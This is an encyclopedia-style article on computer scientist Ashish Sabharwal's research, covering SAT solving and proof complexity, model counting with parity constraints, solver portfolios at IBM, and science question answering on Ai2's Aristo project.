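# Ashish Sabharwal: career and research from satisfiability solvers to language models

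## Doctoral work on satisfiability and proof complexity

Ashish Sabharwal is a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, where he works on automated reasoning and language models. He joined Ai2 in mid-2014, after a doctorate at the University of Washington, five years at Cornell University and more than three years at IBM.

Sabharwal took his first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, where Manindra Agrawal and Somnath Biswas were among his advisers, according to Ai2's profile page *Ashish Sabharwal*. His advisers at Washington were Paul Beame, a theorist who studies how long proofs have to be, and Henry Kautz, an artificial intelligence researcher. Kautz had spent thirteen years at AT&T's laboratories, working on planning and satisfiability among other things, before moving to Seattle in 2000. His curriculum vitae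 lists a $490,000 National Science Foundation grant, shared with Beame from 2001 to 2004, for "Inference in AI, Verification, and Theory: A Unified Approach", a title that would also fit Sabharwal's thesis.

### Satisfiability, search and resolution

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is a set of literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or". Many practical questions can be put in this form. For example, an engineer can check whether a processor design can reach a faulty state by writing a formula that is satisfiable exactly when it can. A SAT solver then either finds a satisfying assignment, which describes the fault, or proves that none exists. By the early 2000s, solvers were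 standard tools in hardware verification, and researchers had used them to settle open problems in group theory.

At the time, the best solvers that could also prove a formula unsatisfiable were still variants of DPLL, a procedure from the early 1960s named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. A DPLL solver picks a variable, gives it a value and simplifies the formula. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one has to be true, so the solver sets it and simplifies again, a step called unit propagation. If every literal of a clause is false, the solver has reached a conflict and returns to the latest choice whose other value it has not tried. If no such choice remains, the formula is unsatisfiable.

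With clause learning, a solver that reaches a conflict works out which of its choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Suppose a formula contains the clauses (not a or b), (not a or c) and (not b or not c), among many others. The solver has set an unrelated variable z to true, and then sets a to true. Propagation makes b and c true, which violates (not b or not c). Because z played no part in the conflict, the solver records the clause (not a). When it later tries z as false, it does not have to derive again that a must be false. In a restart, the solver drops all its current choices and begins the search again, but keeps the clauses it has learned.

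Resolution is a proof system with one rule, which derives (A or B) from (A or x) and (B or not x). To refute a formula, one applies the rule until it yields the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true. For example, a formula might consist of the clauses (x or y), (not x or y) and (not y). Resolving the first two on x gives (y or y), which is the same as y. Resolving y with (not y) gives the empty clause, so no assignment satisfies the formula. This refutation has five clauses, three given and two derived.

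Proof complexity studies how long the shortest proof of a statement must be in a given proof system. It applies to satisfiability solvers because when a DPLL solver declares a formula unsatisfiable, the record of its search can be converted into a resolution refutation of the same size. If every resolution refutation of the formula is long, then every run is long, however the solver picks its variables. The classic example is the pigeonhole principle, which holds that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have one of n holes to themselves. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations of its negation grow exponentially with n, so any solver whose reasoning amounts to resolution needs exponential time on these formulas.

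Satisfiable formulas always have short proofs, since the satisfying assignment is one. They can still take a long time to solve, because one bad early choice may leave the solver with an unsatisfiable sub-problem that it has to refute before it can undo that choice.

### The 2005 thesis

In *Algorithmic applications of propositional proof complexity*, Sabharwal (2005) made three contributions, the most theoretical of which concerned graphs. An independent set is a set of nodes with no edge between any two, a clique is a set with an edge between every two, and a vertex cover is a set that touches every edge. One can write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a given graph has, for example, an independent set of size k. If the graph has none, the length of the shortest refutation limits how fast any resolution-based algorithm can rule it out. Sabharwal proved lower bounds on these lengths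 for all three problems and used them to show that resolution-based algorithms cannot even approximate the answers well in reasonable time. These results do not rest on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, but they cover only algorithms whose reasoning resolution can capture. Part of this work began as a 2001 conference paper with Beame and Russell Impagliazzo on independent sets in random graphs.

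The thesis also gave the first formal framework for analysing clause learning and restarts, and presented solvers that use the structure of the original problem, such as symmetry or a good order for branching on variables. If ten trucks in a delivery problem are interchangeable, for example, a solver that has failed with one should not have to repeat the search with the other nine. Sabharwal built the solver SymChaff on this idea. His entry in the dblp computer science bibliography, *Ashish Sabharwal*, dates it to 2005, with a journal version in 2009.

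### Clause learning as a proof system

Sabharwal developed the framework for clause learning with both of his advisers. It appeared at a conference in 2003 and in full as Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal (2004), *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning*. Practitioners already knew that clause learning let solvers handle problems that no other technique could, but they had no exact account of what it added to DPLL.

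Part of the answer is the reuse of derived clauses. A refutation read off from plain DPLL is tree-like, so it can use each derived clause only once and must derive it again for any further use. Tree-like refutations are sometimes exponentially longer than general ones. Regular resolution lies between the two. It may reuse clauses but may not resolve on the same variable twice along any path from a starting clause to the empty clause. It is exponentially stronger than tree-like resolution and exponentially weaker than general resolution. It was an open question where clause learning fell on this scale.

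To place clause learning among proof systems, Beame and colleagues had to define it as one, which they called CL. A CL proof is a run of DPLL with unit propagation and learning that ends in a conflict when no decisions are in force. Its size is the length of the branching sequence, the list of literals that determines what the solver branches on next. The definition has to allow for different learning schemes, since one conflict can yield several clauses. Each scheme is a way of cutting the graph of implications that led to the conflict, with the decisions on one side and the contradiction on the other. The learned clause consists of the negations of the literals on the decision side that have an edge across the cut.

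Every learned clause has a short resolution derivation from the clauses already known. In the example with a, b and c, resolving (not b or not c) with (not a or b) gives (not a or not c), and resolving that with (not a or c) gives (not a), the clause the solver recorded. Such a derivation never resolves on the same variable twice, so it takes at most n steps for a formula with n variables. The shortest resolution refutation is therefore at most n times as long as the shortest CL proof, so clause learning can never do much better than general resolution.

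It was harder to show that clause learning does much better than the weaker systems. The proof starts with a formula F that has a short refutation in general resolution but only long ones in regular resolution. For each clause C derived in the short refutation, it adds a new variable t, along with clauses that make t true whenever any literal of C is true. When the solver runs on the enlarged formula F′ and branches by setting t to false, every literal of C must be false, and the two clauses from which the refutation derived C immediately contradict each other. With a suitable learning scheme, such as the FirstNewCut scheme that the paper introduces for this purpose, the solver learns exactly C, flips t to true and moves on to the next clause. It therefore retraces the short refutation with one branch per clause and no restarts.

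Regular resolution gains nothing from the new variables. Setting them all to true turns F′ back into F, and fixing variables in this way never lengthens the shortest regular refutation, so F′ is at least as hard for regular resolution as F was. Writing RES for general resolution, REG for regular resolution and f(n) for the gap between them on F, the proof comes down to a chain of inequalities between shortest proof lengths:

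REG(F′) ≥ REG(F) ≥ f(n) · RES(F) > f(n) · CL(F′)

Since formulas with an exponential gap exist, clause learning can give exponentially shorter proofs than regular resolution. The same argument works for any restricted form of resolution with that property about fixing variables. However, the argument uses specially constructed formulas, and building one requires already knowing the short refutation. The authors had not studied how FirstNewCut performs on other formulas. They also left open whether clause learning can match every short regular refutation, or whether each system has shorter proofs for some formulas.

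With unlimited restarts, a slight variant of clause learning is equivalent to general resolution up to a polynomial factor. In the proof, the solver goes through the derived clauses of any resolution refutation in order. For each clause, it sets all the literals to false, reaches a conflict, learns the clause and restarts. It ends up with every clause of the refutation after at most n times as many branching steps as the refutation has clauses. The variant allows the solver to branch on a variable that already has a value. The proof needs this because unit propagation may fix a clause's last literal before the solver branches on it, and an ordinary solver would then skip that branch. The abstract of the 2003 version, Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal's *Understanding the Power of Clause Learning*, had claimed the equivalence for clause learning without that qualification.

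### Experiments on pebbling formulas

Both theorems are about the shortest proofs that exist. Beame and colleagues noted that a short proof may exist and still be very hard to find. A solver has to choose which variable to branch on, what to learn and when to restart, and a bad variable order can make clause learning as slow as plain DPLL.

They used pebbling formulas to test how much the order matters. These formulas describe tasks, some of which must be done before others. Each task is a node in a graph, with a clause listing the ways to accomplish it. If a task (x1 or x2) depends on the tasks (a1 or a2) and (b1 or b2), the formula contains four clauses of the form (not a or not b or x1 or x2), one for each pair of ways to do the earlier tasks. Other clauses require the starting tasks to be done and the final task not to be done, which makes the formula contradictory. Refuting it should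 be easy for a clause learner, which can work up the graph and learn each node's clause from the clauses of the nodes below it.

The solver was zChaff, one of the best of its day, with restarts switched off. The authors wrote an algorithm that reads the task graph, rather than the finished formula, and produces a branching sequence, and they modified zChaff to follow it. Each run had a limit of six hours and 512 MB of memory. These are the results on unsatisfiable formulas from pyramid-shaped graphs:

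| Solver | Layers in graph | Variables | Time to refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| zChaff, learning off (DPLL) | 5 | 30 | 0.24 s |
| | 6 | 42 | 110 s |
| | 7 | 56 | over 6 hours |
| zChaff, unmodified | 40 | 1,640 | 59 s |
| | 65 | 4,290 | out of memory |
| zChaff with branching sequence | 100 | 10,100 | 0.59 s |
| | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 4,251 s |
| | 1,500 | 2,551,500 | 21,097 s |

Learning raised the limit from about 50 variables to a few thousand, and the right order raised it to more than two million. Results were similar on less regular graphs. On one random graph of 110 nodes, unmodified zChaff ran out of memory, while the guided version finished in 0.28 seconds. The guided solver also refuted a formula with 43,254 variables and 1.7 million clauses in about eleven minutes.

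Both versions learned clauses by the same scheme and differed only in the order of branching, so the comparison isolates the difficulty well. zChaff could have found short proofs all along, but its usual rule for choosing variables did not lead to them. The experiments are weaker evidence about practice, because Sabharwal and his coauthors called pebbling formulas somewhat artificial, and the standard benchmark files of the time held only the finished clauses, without the graph or other description that such an algorithm needs. They also tried a much simpler, incomplete branching sequence on another family of formulas, which encode the fact that any partial order on a finite set has a maximal element. The gain was smaller there. Unmodified zChaff ran out of memory at 18 elements, while the guided version handled 35 but failed at 45.

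### The IJCAI-JAIR prize and later results

Ai2's profile of Sabharwal lists a runner-up prize for the best paper of five years from IJCAI, the main international AI conference, and JAIR, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, but does not name the paper. JAIR's rules limit the prize to papers it published in the preceding five calendar years, and two of Sabharwal's could qualify: the 2004 clause-learning paper and *Friends or Foes?* (Domshlak, Hoffmann and Sabharwal, 2009), on planning using satisfiability. The journal's list of winners does not connect the prize with either, so which paper received it is unconfirmed. Kautz, who co-wrote only the 2004 paper, does not list such a prize among the honors on his curriculum vitae, which is slight evidence against that paper.

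Later work removed a limitation of the theorem on restarts. Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche, and independently another group, proved that clause learning as implemented in solvers, with restarts and without branching on variables that already have values, is polynomially equivalent to general resolution. Their model still assumes that the solver always chooses the best variable and value.

It was harder to determine whether solvers need restarts at all. Sabharwal returned to this question in 2014, while at IBM, with his former adviser, Beame. In *Non-Restarting SAT Solvers with Simple Preprocessing Can Efficiently Simulate Resolution*, they studied solvers that never restart but, like real solvers, learn one clause per conflict. They proved that such a solver can match general resolution, up to a polynomial factor, if it first applies a simple preprocessing step that depends only on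 the number of variables. The result does not settle what a solver without restarts can do on the original formula.

A formula can have a short proof that is hard to find. Atserias's 2025 lecture slides, *Proof Complexity and Its Relations to SAT-Solving*, include a proof that finding resolution refutations is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a refutation of every unsatisfiable formula in time polynomial in the formula's size and the length of its shortest refutation. A method like the one for pebbling formulas can work for a family whose structure is known, but under the same assumption, no efficient method of choosing branches will work for all formulas that have short proofs.

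Other researchers have tried to go beyond resolution. In *Improving and Understanding the Power of Satisfaction-Driven Clause Learning*, Oliveras and colleagues (2025) studied solvers that may also add redundant clauses, which do not follow from the formula but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Their solver was significantly faster than ordinary clause learners on the mutilated chessboard, the puzzle of covering a chessboard with dominoes after two opposite corners are removed.

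## Counting solutions at Cornell and combining solvers at IBM

Sabharwal was at Cornell University from 2005 to 2010, where he worked closely with Carla Gomes and Bart Selman of its Intelligent Information Systems Institute. His thesis had dealt with the length of proofs that a formula has no satisfying assignment. At Cornell, he turned to estimating the number of satisfying assignments for formulas that have a great many.

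### Counting with parity constraints

Model counting means computing how many solutions, or satisfying assignments, a formula has. It is useful in probabilistic reasoning, where one can often find the probability of an event by counting the assignments in which it happens. Counting is much harder than satisfiability because a SAT solver can stop at the first solution, while a counter has to account for all of them, and there may be more than 10^40.

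Among existing programs, Relsat counted solutions exactly by continuing a DPLL search past each one it found. Cachet, which Sabharwal's advisers Beame and Kautz had helped to write, often did better by storing and reusing the counts of sub-problems, but neither program handled large formulas well. ApproxCount, which Selman had co-written, could handle larger formulas by estimating the count from random samples of the solutions, but it didn't guarantee that the estimate was close.

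In 2006, Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman presented MBound in *Model Counting*. The algorithm uses an ordinary SAT solver to get guaranteed bounds on a formula's number of solutions. It relies on parity (XOR) constraints, which require either an odd or an even number of the chosen variables to be true. For any choice of variables, every assignment satisfies exactly one of the two constraints. So if one picks the variables at random and tosses a coin to decide between odd and even, each solution of the formula has a probability of exactly one half of satisfying the constraint, however the solutions are distributed in the search space.

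In its simplest form, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Add s random parity constraints to the formula.
2. Run a SAT solver on the result.
3. Repeat this t times, with new random constraints each time.
4. If the solver finds a solution every time, report that the original formula has more than 2^(s−α) solutions. The number α is a safety margin called the slack, and is at least 1.

Each constraint roughly halves the number of solutions, so a formula that remains satisfiable after s constraints probably had about 2^s solutions or more. Suppose seven trials, each with ten constraints, are all satisfiable. With a slack of 1, MBound reports a lower bound of 2^(10−1) = 512. If the formula had 512 solutions or fewer, each would survive ten constraints with probability 1/1,024, so an average of at most half a solution would survive per trial. The probability that any solution survives cannot exceed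 this average, so each trial would be satisfiable with probability at most 1/2. The probability that all seven trials are satisfiable would then be at most 2^−7, or less than 1%.

In general, the error probability is at most 2^(−αt), so running more trials or reporting a weaker bound reduces it. The algorithm also works even if some trials are unsatisfiable. If at least 15 out of 20 are satisfiable, the bound 2^(s−2) is correct with probability at least 0.998, but the stronger bound 2^(s−1) is only guaranteed to be correct with probability at least 0.66.

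If most trials are unsatisfiable, MBound can report an upper bound of 2^(s+α) instead. The proof requires each constraint to involve half of the formula's variables. Any two solutions then survive independently of each other, so the number of survivors rarely falls far below its average. Short constraints don't guarantee this, because two solutions that differ in only a few variables usually satisfy the same ones. In the worst case, a few trials keep an enormous number of solutions and the rest keep none. Most trials are then unsatisfiable even though the formula has many solutions, and the upper bound is too low.

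The lower bound holds for constraints of any length, since its proof uses only the average number of survivors. The method can therefore use short parity constraints, which makes it practical, because long ones slow a SAT solver down badly. A solver can infer a variable's value from a parity constraint only after it has set all the other variables in it. This happens often when the constraint has four or five variables, but only deep in the search when it has a hundred.

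### Results on Ramsey, Schur and clique-coloring problems

Gomes and colleagues tested MBound on three hard combinatorial problems, using the solver MiniSat. The Ramsey problem is to color every edge between n nodes red or blue so that no four nodes are joined only by red edges and no five only by blue ones. The Schur problem is to divide the numbers from 1 to n into five sets, none of which contains the sum of two of its own members. The clique-coloring problem is to construct a graph that contains a clique of a given size but needs no more than a given number of colors to keep neighboring nodes different.

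They used seven trials and a slack of 1, so each MBound figure below is a lower bound with 99% confidence:

| Problem | MBound | Relsat, after 12 hours | ApproxCount (no guarantee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey, 20 nodes | 1.2 × 10^30, under 2 hours | at least 7.1 × 10^8 | about 1.8 × 10^19, 4 hours |
| Ramsey, 23 nodes | 1.8 × 10^19, under 2 hours | at least 1.9 × 10^5 | about 7.7 × 10^12, 5 hours |
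| Schur, 100 numbers | 2.8 × 10^14, under 2 hours | none | about 2.3 × 10^11, 7 hours |
| Schur, 140 numbers | 6.7 × 10^7, under 5 hours | none | none after 12 hours |
| Clique coloring, 18 nodes | 2.1 × 10^40, 3 minutes | at least 2.8 × 10^26 | none after 12 hours |
| Clique coloring, 20 nodes | 2.2 × 10^46, 9 minutes | at least 2.3 × 10^20 | none after 12 hours |

Cachet, which does not report partial counts, finished none of these problems in 12 hours. ApproxCount gave some answers, but its estimate for the Ramsey problem with 23 nodes was at least two million times too low if MBound's bound is right.

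The best solvers of the time could not find even one solution to the larger Schur problem in about 12 hours. With 27 random parity constraints added, MiniSat found one. The constraints remove most of the solutions, but they leave the solver a much smaller space to search. Gomes had earlier used constraints designed by hand for particular problems in the same way, a technique called streamlining.

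A correct lower bound can still be far too low. On four formulas with known counts, ranging from 10^11 to 10^29, MBound's bounds were between about 5 and 24 times too low. A variant called Hybrid-MBound passes the constrained formula to an exact counter and scales up the number of solutions that remain. Its bounds were within a factor of about 2.4 of the true counts on three of the four formulas, but on the fourth even the constrained formula was too hard to count. Hybrid-MBound also raised the bound for the larger Schur problem from 6.7 × 10^7 to 1.8 × 10^12, so MBound's bound had been at least 10,000 times too low.

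### The dispute over priority

The paper won one of the 2006 Outstanding Paper Awards at AAAI, a leading AI conference. This is very likely the AAAI award in Ai2's profile of Sabharwal. *AI Follows Theory* (2008), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, also mentions the award, but the blogger's main purpose was to object that the idea was not new. Larry Stockmeyer had published a paper on approximate counting in 1985, and the blogger considered its algorithm and analysis essentially the same. Stockmeyer used random hash functions, which also cut down a set of solutions in a controlled way.

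Gomes and colleagues had not cited Stockmeyer, but they credited Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, who in 1986 used random parity constraints to show that formulas with at most one solution are essentially as hard to solve as formulas in general. The missing citation especially disappointed one reader of the blog because Sabharwal had trained in theory under Beame. The reader thought the conference's reviewers should have noticed it too.

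The blogger was right about the basic idea and the missing citation, but did not mention the length of the constraints. As another reader replied, a backtracking solver would have to evaluate long parity constraints at every node of its search, so a direct implementation of the older method would have failed. The Ramsey problem with 23 nodes has 253 variables, and a long constraint would involve about 126 of them. Gomes and colleagues used constraints with four or five variables and proved that the lower bound still holds. The proof is only a few lines long, but without it the figures in the table would have been estimates with no guarantee.

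### From counting to probabilistic inference

Sabharwal continued to work on parity constraints for a decade. In 2006, he, Gomes and Selman also used them to sample solutions almost uniformly, by removing most solutions with the constraints and choosing among the rest. The next year, with Jörg Hoffmann, they reported that in experiments on structured problems, very short constraints could work as well as long ones.

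With Stefano Ermon, the three extended the method from counting to weighted sums. In probabilistic models, each assignment has a weight, and one often needs the sum of the weights, called the partition function, to turn them into probabilities. *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality* (2013) searches for the heaviest assignment that satisfies the random constraints, where the earlier method checked whether any solution did. If the heaviest assignment left after i random constraints typically has weight w, then roughly 2^i assignments have a weight of at least w. Repeating this for each i shows roughly how the weights are distributed, which gives an estimate of their sum that is correct within a constant factor with high probability. However, each search is a hard optimization problem.

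In *Optimization With Parity Constraints* (2013), the group showed that those searches are computationally hard by relating them to the decoding of error-correcting codes. They also gave an integer-programming method that finds upper and lower bounds on the sum. According to Ai2's list of Sabharwal's publications, the paper was runner-up for best paper at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, and won its best student paper award.

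By 2016, many approximate counters used parity constraints to define random subsets of the assignments, then searched those subsets. The main gap in the 2006 analysis was the upper bound for short constraints. Shengjia Zhao, Tum Chaturapruek, Sabharwal and Ermon addressed it in *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2016), after Sabharwal had left IBM. They determined how long constraints must be, asymptotically, to give the same guarantees as long ones, and found the first non-trivial upper bounds that hold for arbitrarily short constraints.

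### Conservation planning and scheduling

According to Ai2's profile, Sabharwal was also a major contributor to a $10 million proposal to the National Science Foundation that led to the Institute for Computational Sustainability. Computational sustainability applies methods such as optimization to environmental and social problems. For example, Sabharwal, Gomes and others worked on designing a wildlife corridor for grizzly bears in the northern Rocky Mountains. Each parcel of land has a price and a value as habitat, and the planner has to find a connected set of parcels that joins the existing reserves and has the highest total habitat value the budget allows.

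This task involves deciding whether the budget can pay for any corridor and, if it can, finding the best one. In a 2007 paper, Sabharwal and his coauthors found that proving a corridor optimal can be much easier than proving that no affordable corridor exists. Their later method handled the two parts in separate phases, so testing for an affordable corridor took much less computation.

*Revisiting the Sequence Constraint*, another paper from Cornell, won the best paper award in 2006 at CP, the main conference on constraint programming. In it, Willem-Jan van Hoeve, Gilles Pesant, Louis-Martin Rousseau and Sabharwal studied sequence constraints, which limit how often something may occur in any stretch of a given length. For instance, a car factory may be able to fit sunroofs to only one in any three consecutive cars. If the fourth car has a sunroof, the second, third, fifth and sixth cannot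 have one. A filtering algorithm removes such impossible options before the search reaches them. The paper gave the first algorithm that removes all of them for this kind of constraint in polynomial time.

*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning*, Sabharwal's 2004 paper with Beame and Kautz, was runner-up for the IJCAI-JAIR prize covering 2003 to 2008, according to Ai2's publication list.

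### Solver portfolios at IBM

Sabharwal next spent more than three years at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, until mid-2014. He began in the Business Analytics and Math Sciences department and later moved into Smarter Energy Systems and Cognitive Algorithms. His publications from this period are mainly about solvers, optimization and probabilistic inference, and he wrote many of them with his colleague Horst Samulowitz.

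In one of these papers, *Resolution and Parallelizability* (2013), George Katsirelos, Sabharwal, Samulowitz and Laurent Simon used proof complexity to explain why SAT solvers gain so little from parallel computers. They examined the resolution proofs that solvers produce. If a proof contains a long chain of clauses, each derived from the one before, those clauses must be derived in order, however many processors are available. They found such bottlenecks in typical proofs and concluded that better rules for sharing clauses between processors would not be enough to remove them. The most successful parallel solvers in recent competitions had instead run different solvers side by side with little or no communication.

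A solver portfolio is a set of solvers with a rule that picks or schedules them for each formula. It can outperform any one of them because one solver may take a few seconds on a formula that another cannot finish. To pick a solver, the portfolio measures features of the formula, such as its number of clauses per variable. It then compares these with the features of training formulas on which all the solvers have run, and chooses the solver that did best on similar ones.

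Choosing the wrong solver can waste the entire time limit. In *Algorithm Selection and Scheduling* (2011), Serdar Kadioglu, Yuri Malitsky, Sabharwal, Samulowitz and Meinolf Sellmann reduced this risk by combining selection with a schedule. Suppose the limit is 1,000 seconds and there are ten training formulas. Solver A can solve the first six within 300 seconds each, and solver B can solve the fifth to the ninth within 500 seconds each. A alone would solve six and B alone five, but running A for 300 seconds and then B for 500 would solve nine and leave 200 seconds for another solver.

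Finding the best schedule is an optimization problem in which each option pairs a solver with a length of time to run it. There are too many options to consider at once, so the researchers used column generation, which starts with a few and adds others only when they can improve the schedule. They tested fixed schedules and schedules that depend on the formula, and found that combining scheduling with selection significantly improved on selection alone.

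In 2013, Malitsky, Sabharwal, Samulowitz and Sellmann published a cost-sensitive method that changed how the portfolio picks a solver. It repeatedly divides the training formulas into clusters by their features, choosing divisions in which a single solver does well within each cluster. The portfolio then matches a new formula to a cluster by its features and runs the solver that suits that cluster. The method is cost-sensitive because it considers how bad each mistake is. Picking a solver that never finishes is much worse than picking one that takes 20 seconds when another would take 10.

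### The SAT Competition results

According to Ai2's profile, Sabharwal was on the IBM team that won in SAT Competitions from 2011 to 2013. The organizers' records confirm this most clearly for 2013, and the 2012 award was narrower than the profile suggests.

Ai2's publication list credits the team's portfolio, 3S, with winning the crafted and random categories in 2011 and taking seven medals in total that year. Crafted formulas are ones that people design to be difficult, such as puzzles. The total is plausible because each category had separate medals for satisfiable formulas, unsatisfiable formulas and both together, and the 2011 organizers also ranked solvers separately by processor time and elapsed time (Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues, *The International SAT Solver Competitions*). SATzilla, the only portfolio in the competitions from 2003 to 2009, did not enter in 2011.

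Sabharwal was also one of the four judges in 2011. Under the rules in SAT Competition's *Results available*, judges could compete if they published a digital fingerprint of their solver, or of a precise description of it, before they could see anyone else's entry. The competition's website lists fingerprints for two descriptions from Sabharwal, one of them joint work.

Some of the organizers had doubts about portfolios in general. Järvisalo and colleagues noted that combining the winners of earlier competitions is an easy way to do well, but solves no problems that existing solvers could not already solve. One of them, Olivier Roussel, had entered a baseline program that ran a few fixed solvers in parallel, and it did unexpectedly well. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find new algorithms, but it matters less to someone who has a formula to solve and does not know which solver will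 suit it.

3S had come only tenth on application formulas in 2011, so for their next entry the researchers added a way for solvers in a schedule to pass on what they had learned, and a check on whether to switch away from the chosen solver. In their own tests on the 2011 formulas, the improved portfolio came within one formula of the winner. At the SAT Challenge, which replaced the SAT Competition in 2012, the team's Industrial Satisfiability Solver won the award for the best "interacting multi-engine" solver on application formulas. It came third overall in that track, solving 499 of 600 formulas, behind two versions of SATzilla that solved 531 and 515. Balint, Belov and colleagues also report in *Overview and Analysis of the SAT Challenge 2012 Solver Competition* that CCASat, a single new local-search solver, beat every portfolio on random satisfiable formulas and solved over 30% more of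 them than the runner-up.

In 2013, portfolios built with the clustering method won two tracks of the SAT Competition. *SAT Competition 2013* (Balint, Belov and colleagues, 2013) lists Malitsky, Sabharwal, Samulowitz and Sellmann first in the open track, where their eight-core portfolio solved 234 formulas and the runner-up solved 231. They also won the track for random formulas, both satisfiable and unsatisfiable, solving 179 to the runner-up's 151. According to the full rankings in SAT Competition's *Winners per category*, the team's best portfolio for application formulas came fourth, with 206 solved against 231 for the winner, Armin Biere's Lingeling. Its entry for hard combinatorial formulas came twentieth.

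## Question answering and agents on the Aristo team

In mid-2014, Sabharwal moved to Ai2 and began working on Aristo, a project to build a program that could pass school science exams. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2 and its interim chief executive from 2022 to 2023, leads the project, according to Ai2's *Peter Clark*. Exams suited the project because the questions are in ordinary English and often need some reasoning as well as facts, and because anyone can check the score against the official answers.

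Tushar Khot, a frequent co-author of Sabharwal's, came to Ai2 the same year and worked on structured approaches to question answering until 2018, according to Khot's *Tushar Research CV 2024*. At first the team turned textbook sentences into logical rules. Programs extracted many of these rules, so some were incomplete or wrong. The researchers therefore tried Markov logic, which gives each rule a weight, so that breaking a rule makes a conclusion less probable but not impossible. Their best version, Praline (2015), was only about as accurate as methods that compare words, according to its abstract in Ai2's publication list.

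Ai2's profile of Sabharwal lists a best paper award from AKBC, a workshop on building knowledge bases automatically, but doesn't name the paper. The winning paper is probably *Automatic Construction of Inference-Supporting Knowledge Bases* (2014), which Sabharwal wrote with Clark and others for that year's workshop. Clark's profile also lists an AKBC award.

### Answering questions by integer programming

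Sabharwal's background in combinatorial search was more useful in the next system, TableILP, which treated answering a question as an optimization problem. Daniel Khashabi, then at the University of Illinois, presented it with Khot, Sabharwal, Clark and others in *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge* (2016).

The system's knowledge was in tables whose cells held short phrases. One of its sample questions, from a New York exam for fourth graders (nine- and ten-year-olds), asks which month has the longest period of daylight in New York State: June, March, December or September. No single row contains the answer, but four rows together support it:

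| Table | Row |
|---|---|
| State, country | New York State, USA |
| Country, hemisphere | United States, Northern |
| Hemisphere, orbital event, month | North, Summer Solstice, June |
| Orbital event, length of day | Summer Solstice, Long |

"New York State" in the question matches a cell in the first row. "USA" then matches "United States", "Northern" matches "North", and the two mentions of the summer solstice match each other. The last row connects to "longest period of daylight", and the third row connects to the answer "June". For a question about New Zealand, the same kind of chain would pass through the southern hemisphere and end at December.

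To find such a chain, TableILP first picks the seven tables most relevant to the question and up to 20 rows from each. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the parts of the question, the possible answers, the table cells and the column headers. Each edge joins two nodes with similar meanings and has a weight between 0 and 1. TableILP must then choose a connected part of this graph that includes some of the question, at least one table cell and exactly one answer.

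An integer linear program expresses this choice with variables that must be 0 or 1. For each edge e, y(e) is 1 if the chain uses the edge. Other variables, written x, record which rows, tables and answers it uses. In simplified form, the program is:

maximize Σ w(e) · y(e) − penalties for extra rows and tables

subject to a list of linear inequalities. For example, x(row) ≥ y(e) means that if the chain uses an edge touching a cell, it also uses that cell's row. In a SAT formula, the same condition would be the clause (not y or x). A SAT solver would stop at any chain that met the conditions, while an integer-programming solver looks for the one with the highest score. A typical question produced about 1,000 variables and 4,400 inequalities, and took four seconds.

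Khashabi and colleagues tested the system on 129 unseen multiple-choice questions from six years of the New York Regents fourth-grade exam, leaving out questions with diagrams:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Markov logic (Praline) | 47.5% |
| Text search over the same tables, written as sentences | 51.2% |
| Text search over a large collection of sentences | 58.5% |
| Word co-occurrence on the web | 60.7% |
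| TableILP | 61.5% |
| TableILP with the two methods above it | 69.0% |

TableILP's lead over the word-based methods is too small to be statistically significant on 129 questions. But combining the methods helped, because TableILP tended to answer different questions correctly, including 27 of the 50 that the co-occurrence method got wrong. An earlier Aristo ensemble had scored 71.3% on the same exams with a weaker version of the integer program, but it also included a rule-based solver.

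Much of the score depended on combining facts. It fell to 51.0% when the researchers allowed only one row per answer. But long chains were rare. The average answer used 2.3 rows from 1.3 tables, so the system mostly combined rows of the same table. For example, it needed four rows of a table of weather terms to identify sleet, rain, snow and hail as forms of precipitation.

The researchers also replaced the wrong answers with irrelevant words that often appear near the question's words online, such as "history" for the daylight question. TableILP had scored 85.0% on the development questions used in this test. After the change, it lost 12% of its score, while text search lost 20% and co-occurrence lost 33%. The team had partly designed the tables around these questions, so the test may overstate how robust TableILP would be on new ones.

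Building the tables took a lot of manual work. In 2017, Khot, Sabharwal and Clark replaced them with short facts extracted automatically from text, and their system did significantly better than TableILP on complex questions.

### From SciTail and ARC to the Regents exam

Researchers also needed harder questions to train and compare systems. In SciTail (2018), Khot, Sabharwal and Clark turned science questions into a test of entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence supports another. They combined each question and a possible answer into a statement and paired it with a sentence from the web. The web sentences had not been written for the task and often shared many words with the statement whether or not they supported it, so counting shared words did not help much. Leading entailment systems did only modestly better than always choosing the more common label. A new model that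 used the structure of the sentences improved accuracy by 5%.

Later in 2018, OpenAI tested its first GPT model on SciTail. The model, which had learned to predict text before training on particular tasks, scored 88.3%, five points above the previous best result.

In 2018, Clark, Khot, Sabharwal and others published the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of 7,787 science questions from school exams. Its Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that both a text-search method and a word co-occurrence method got wrong. None of the systems the researchers tested on this set, including TableILP, did significantly better than random guessing.

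In its September 2019 newsletter, Ai2 announced that Aristo had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice part of the eighth-grade New York Regents science exam, excluding questions with diagrams. The exact score was 91.6%. Aristo also scored over 83% on twelfth-grade questions. Three years earlier, the best system in a public competition had scored 59.3% on eighth-grade questions.

Language models were responsible for most of the improvement. Aristo by then combined eight solvers, and the strongest used RoBERTa, a Facebook language model trained to predict missing words in a large amount of text. The team trained it further on reading-comprehension and science questions. It scored each possible answer after reading the question together with sentences from a text search. The ensemble still included the solver that Khot, Sabharwal and Clark had built from extracted facts, but the language models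 did far better on their own. They worked without anyone specifying what a good chain of facts looked like, but produced no chain that a person could check.

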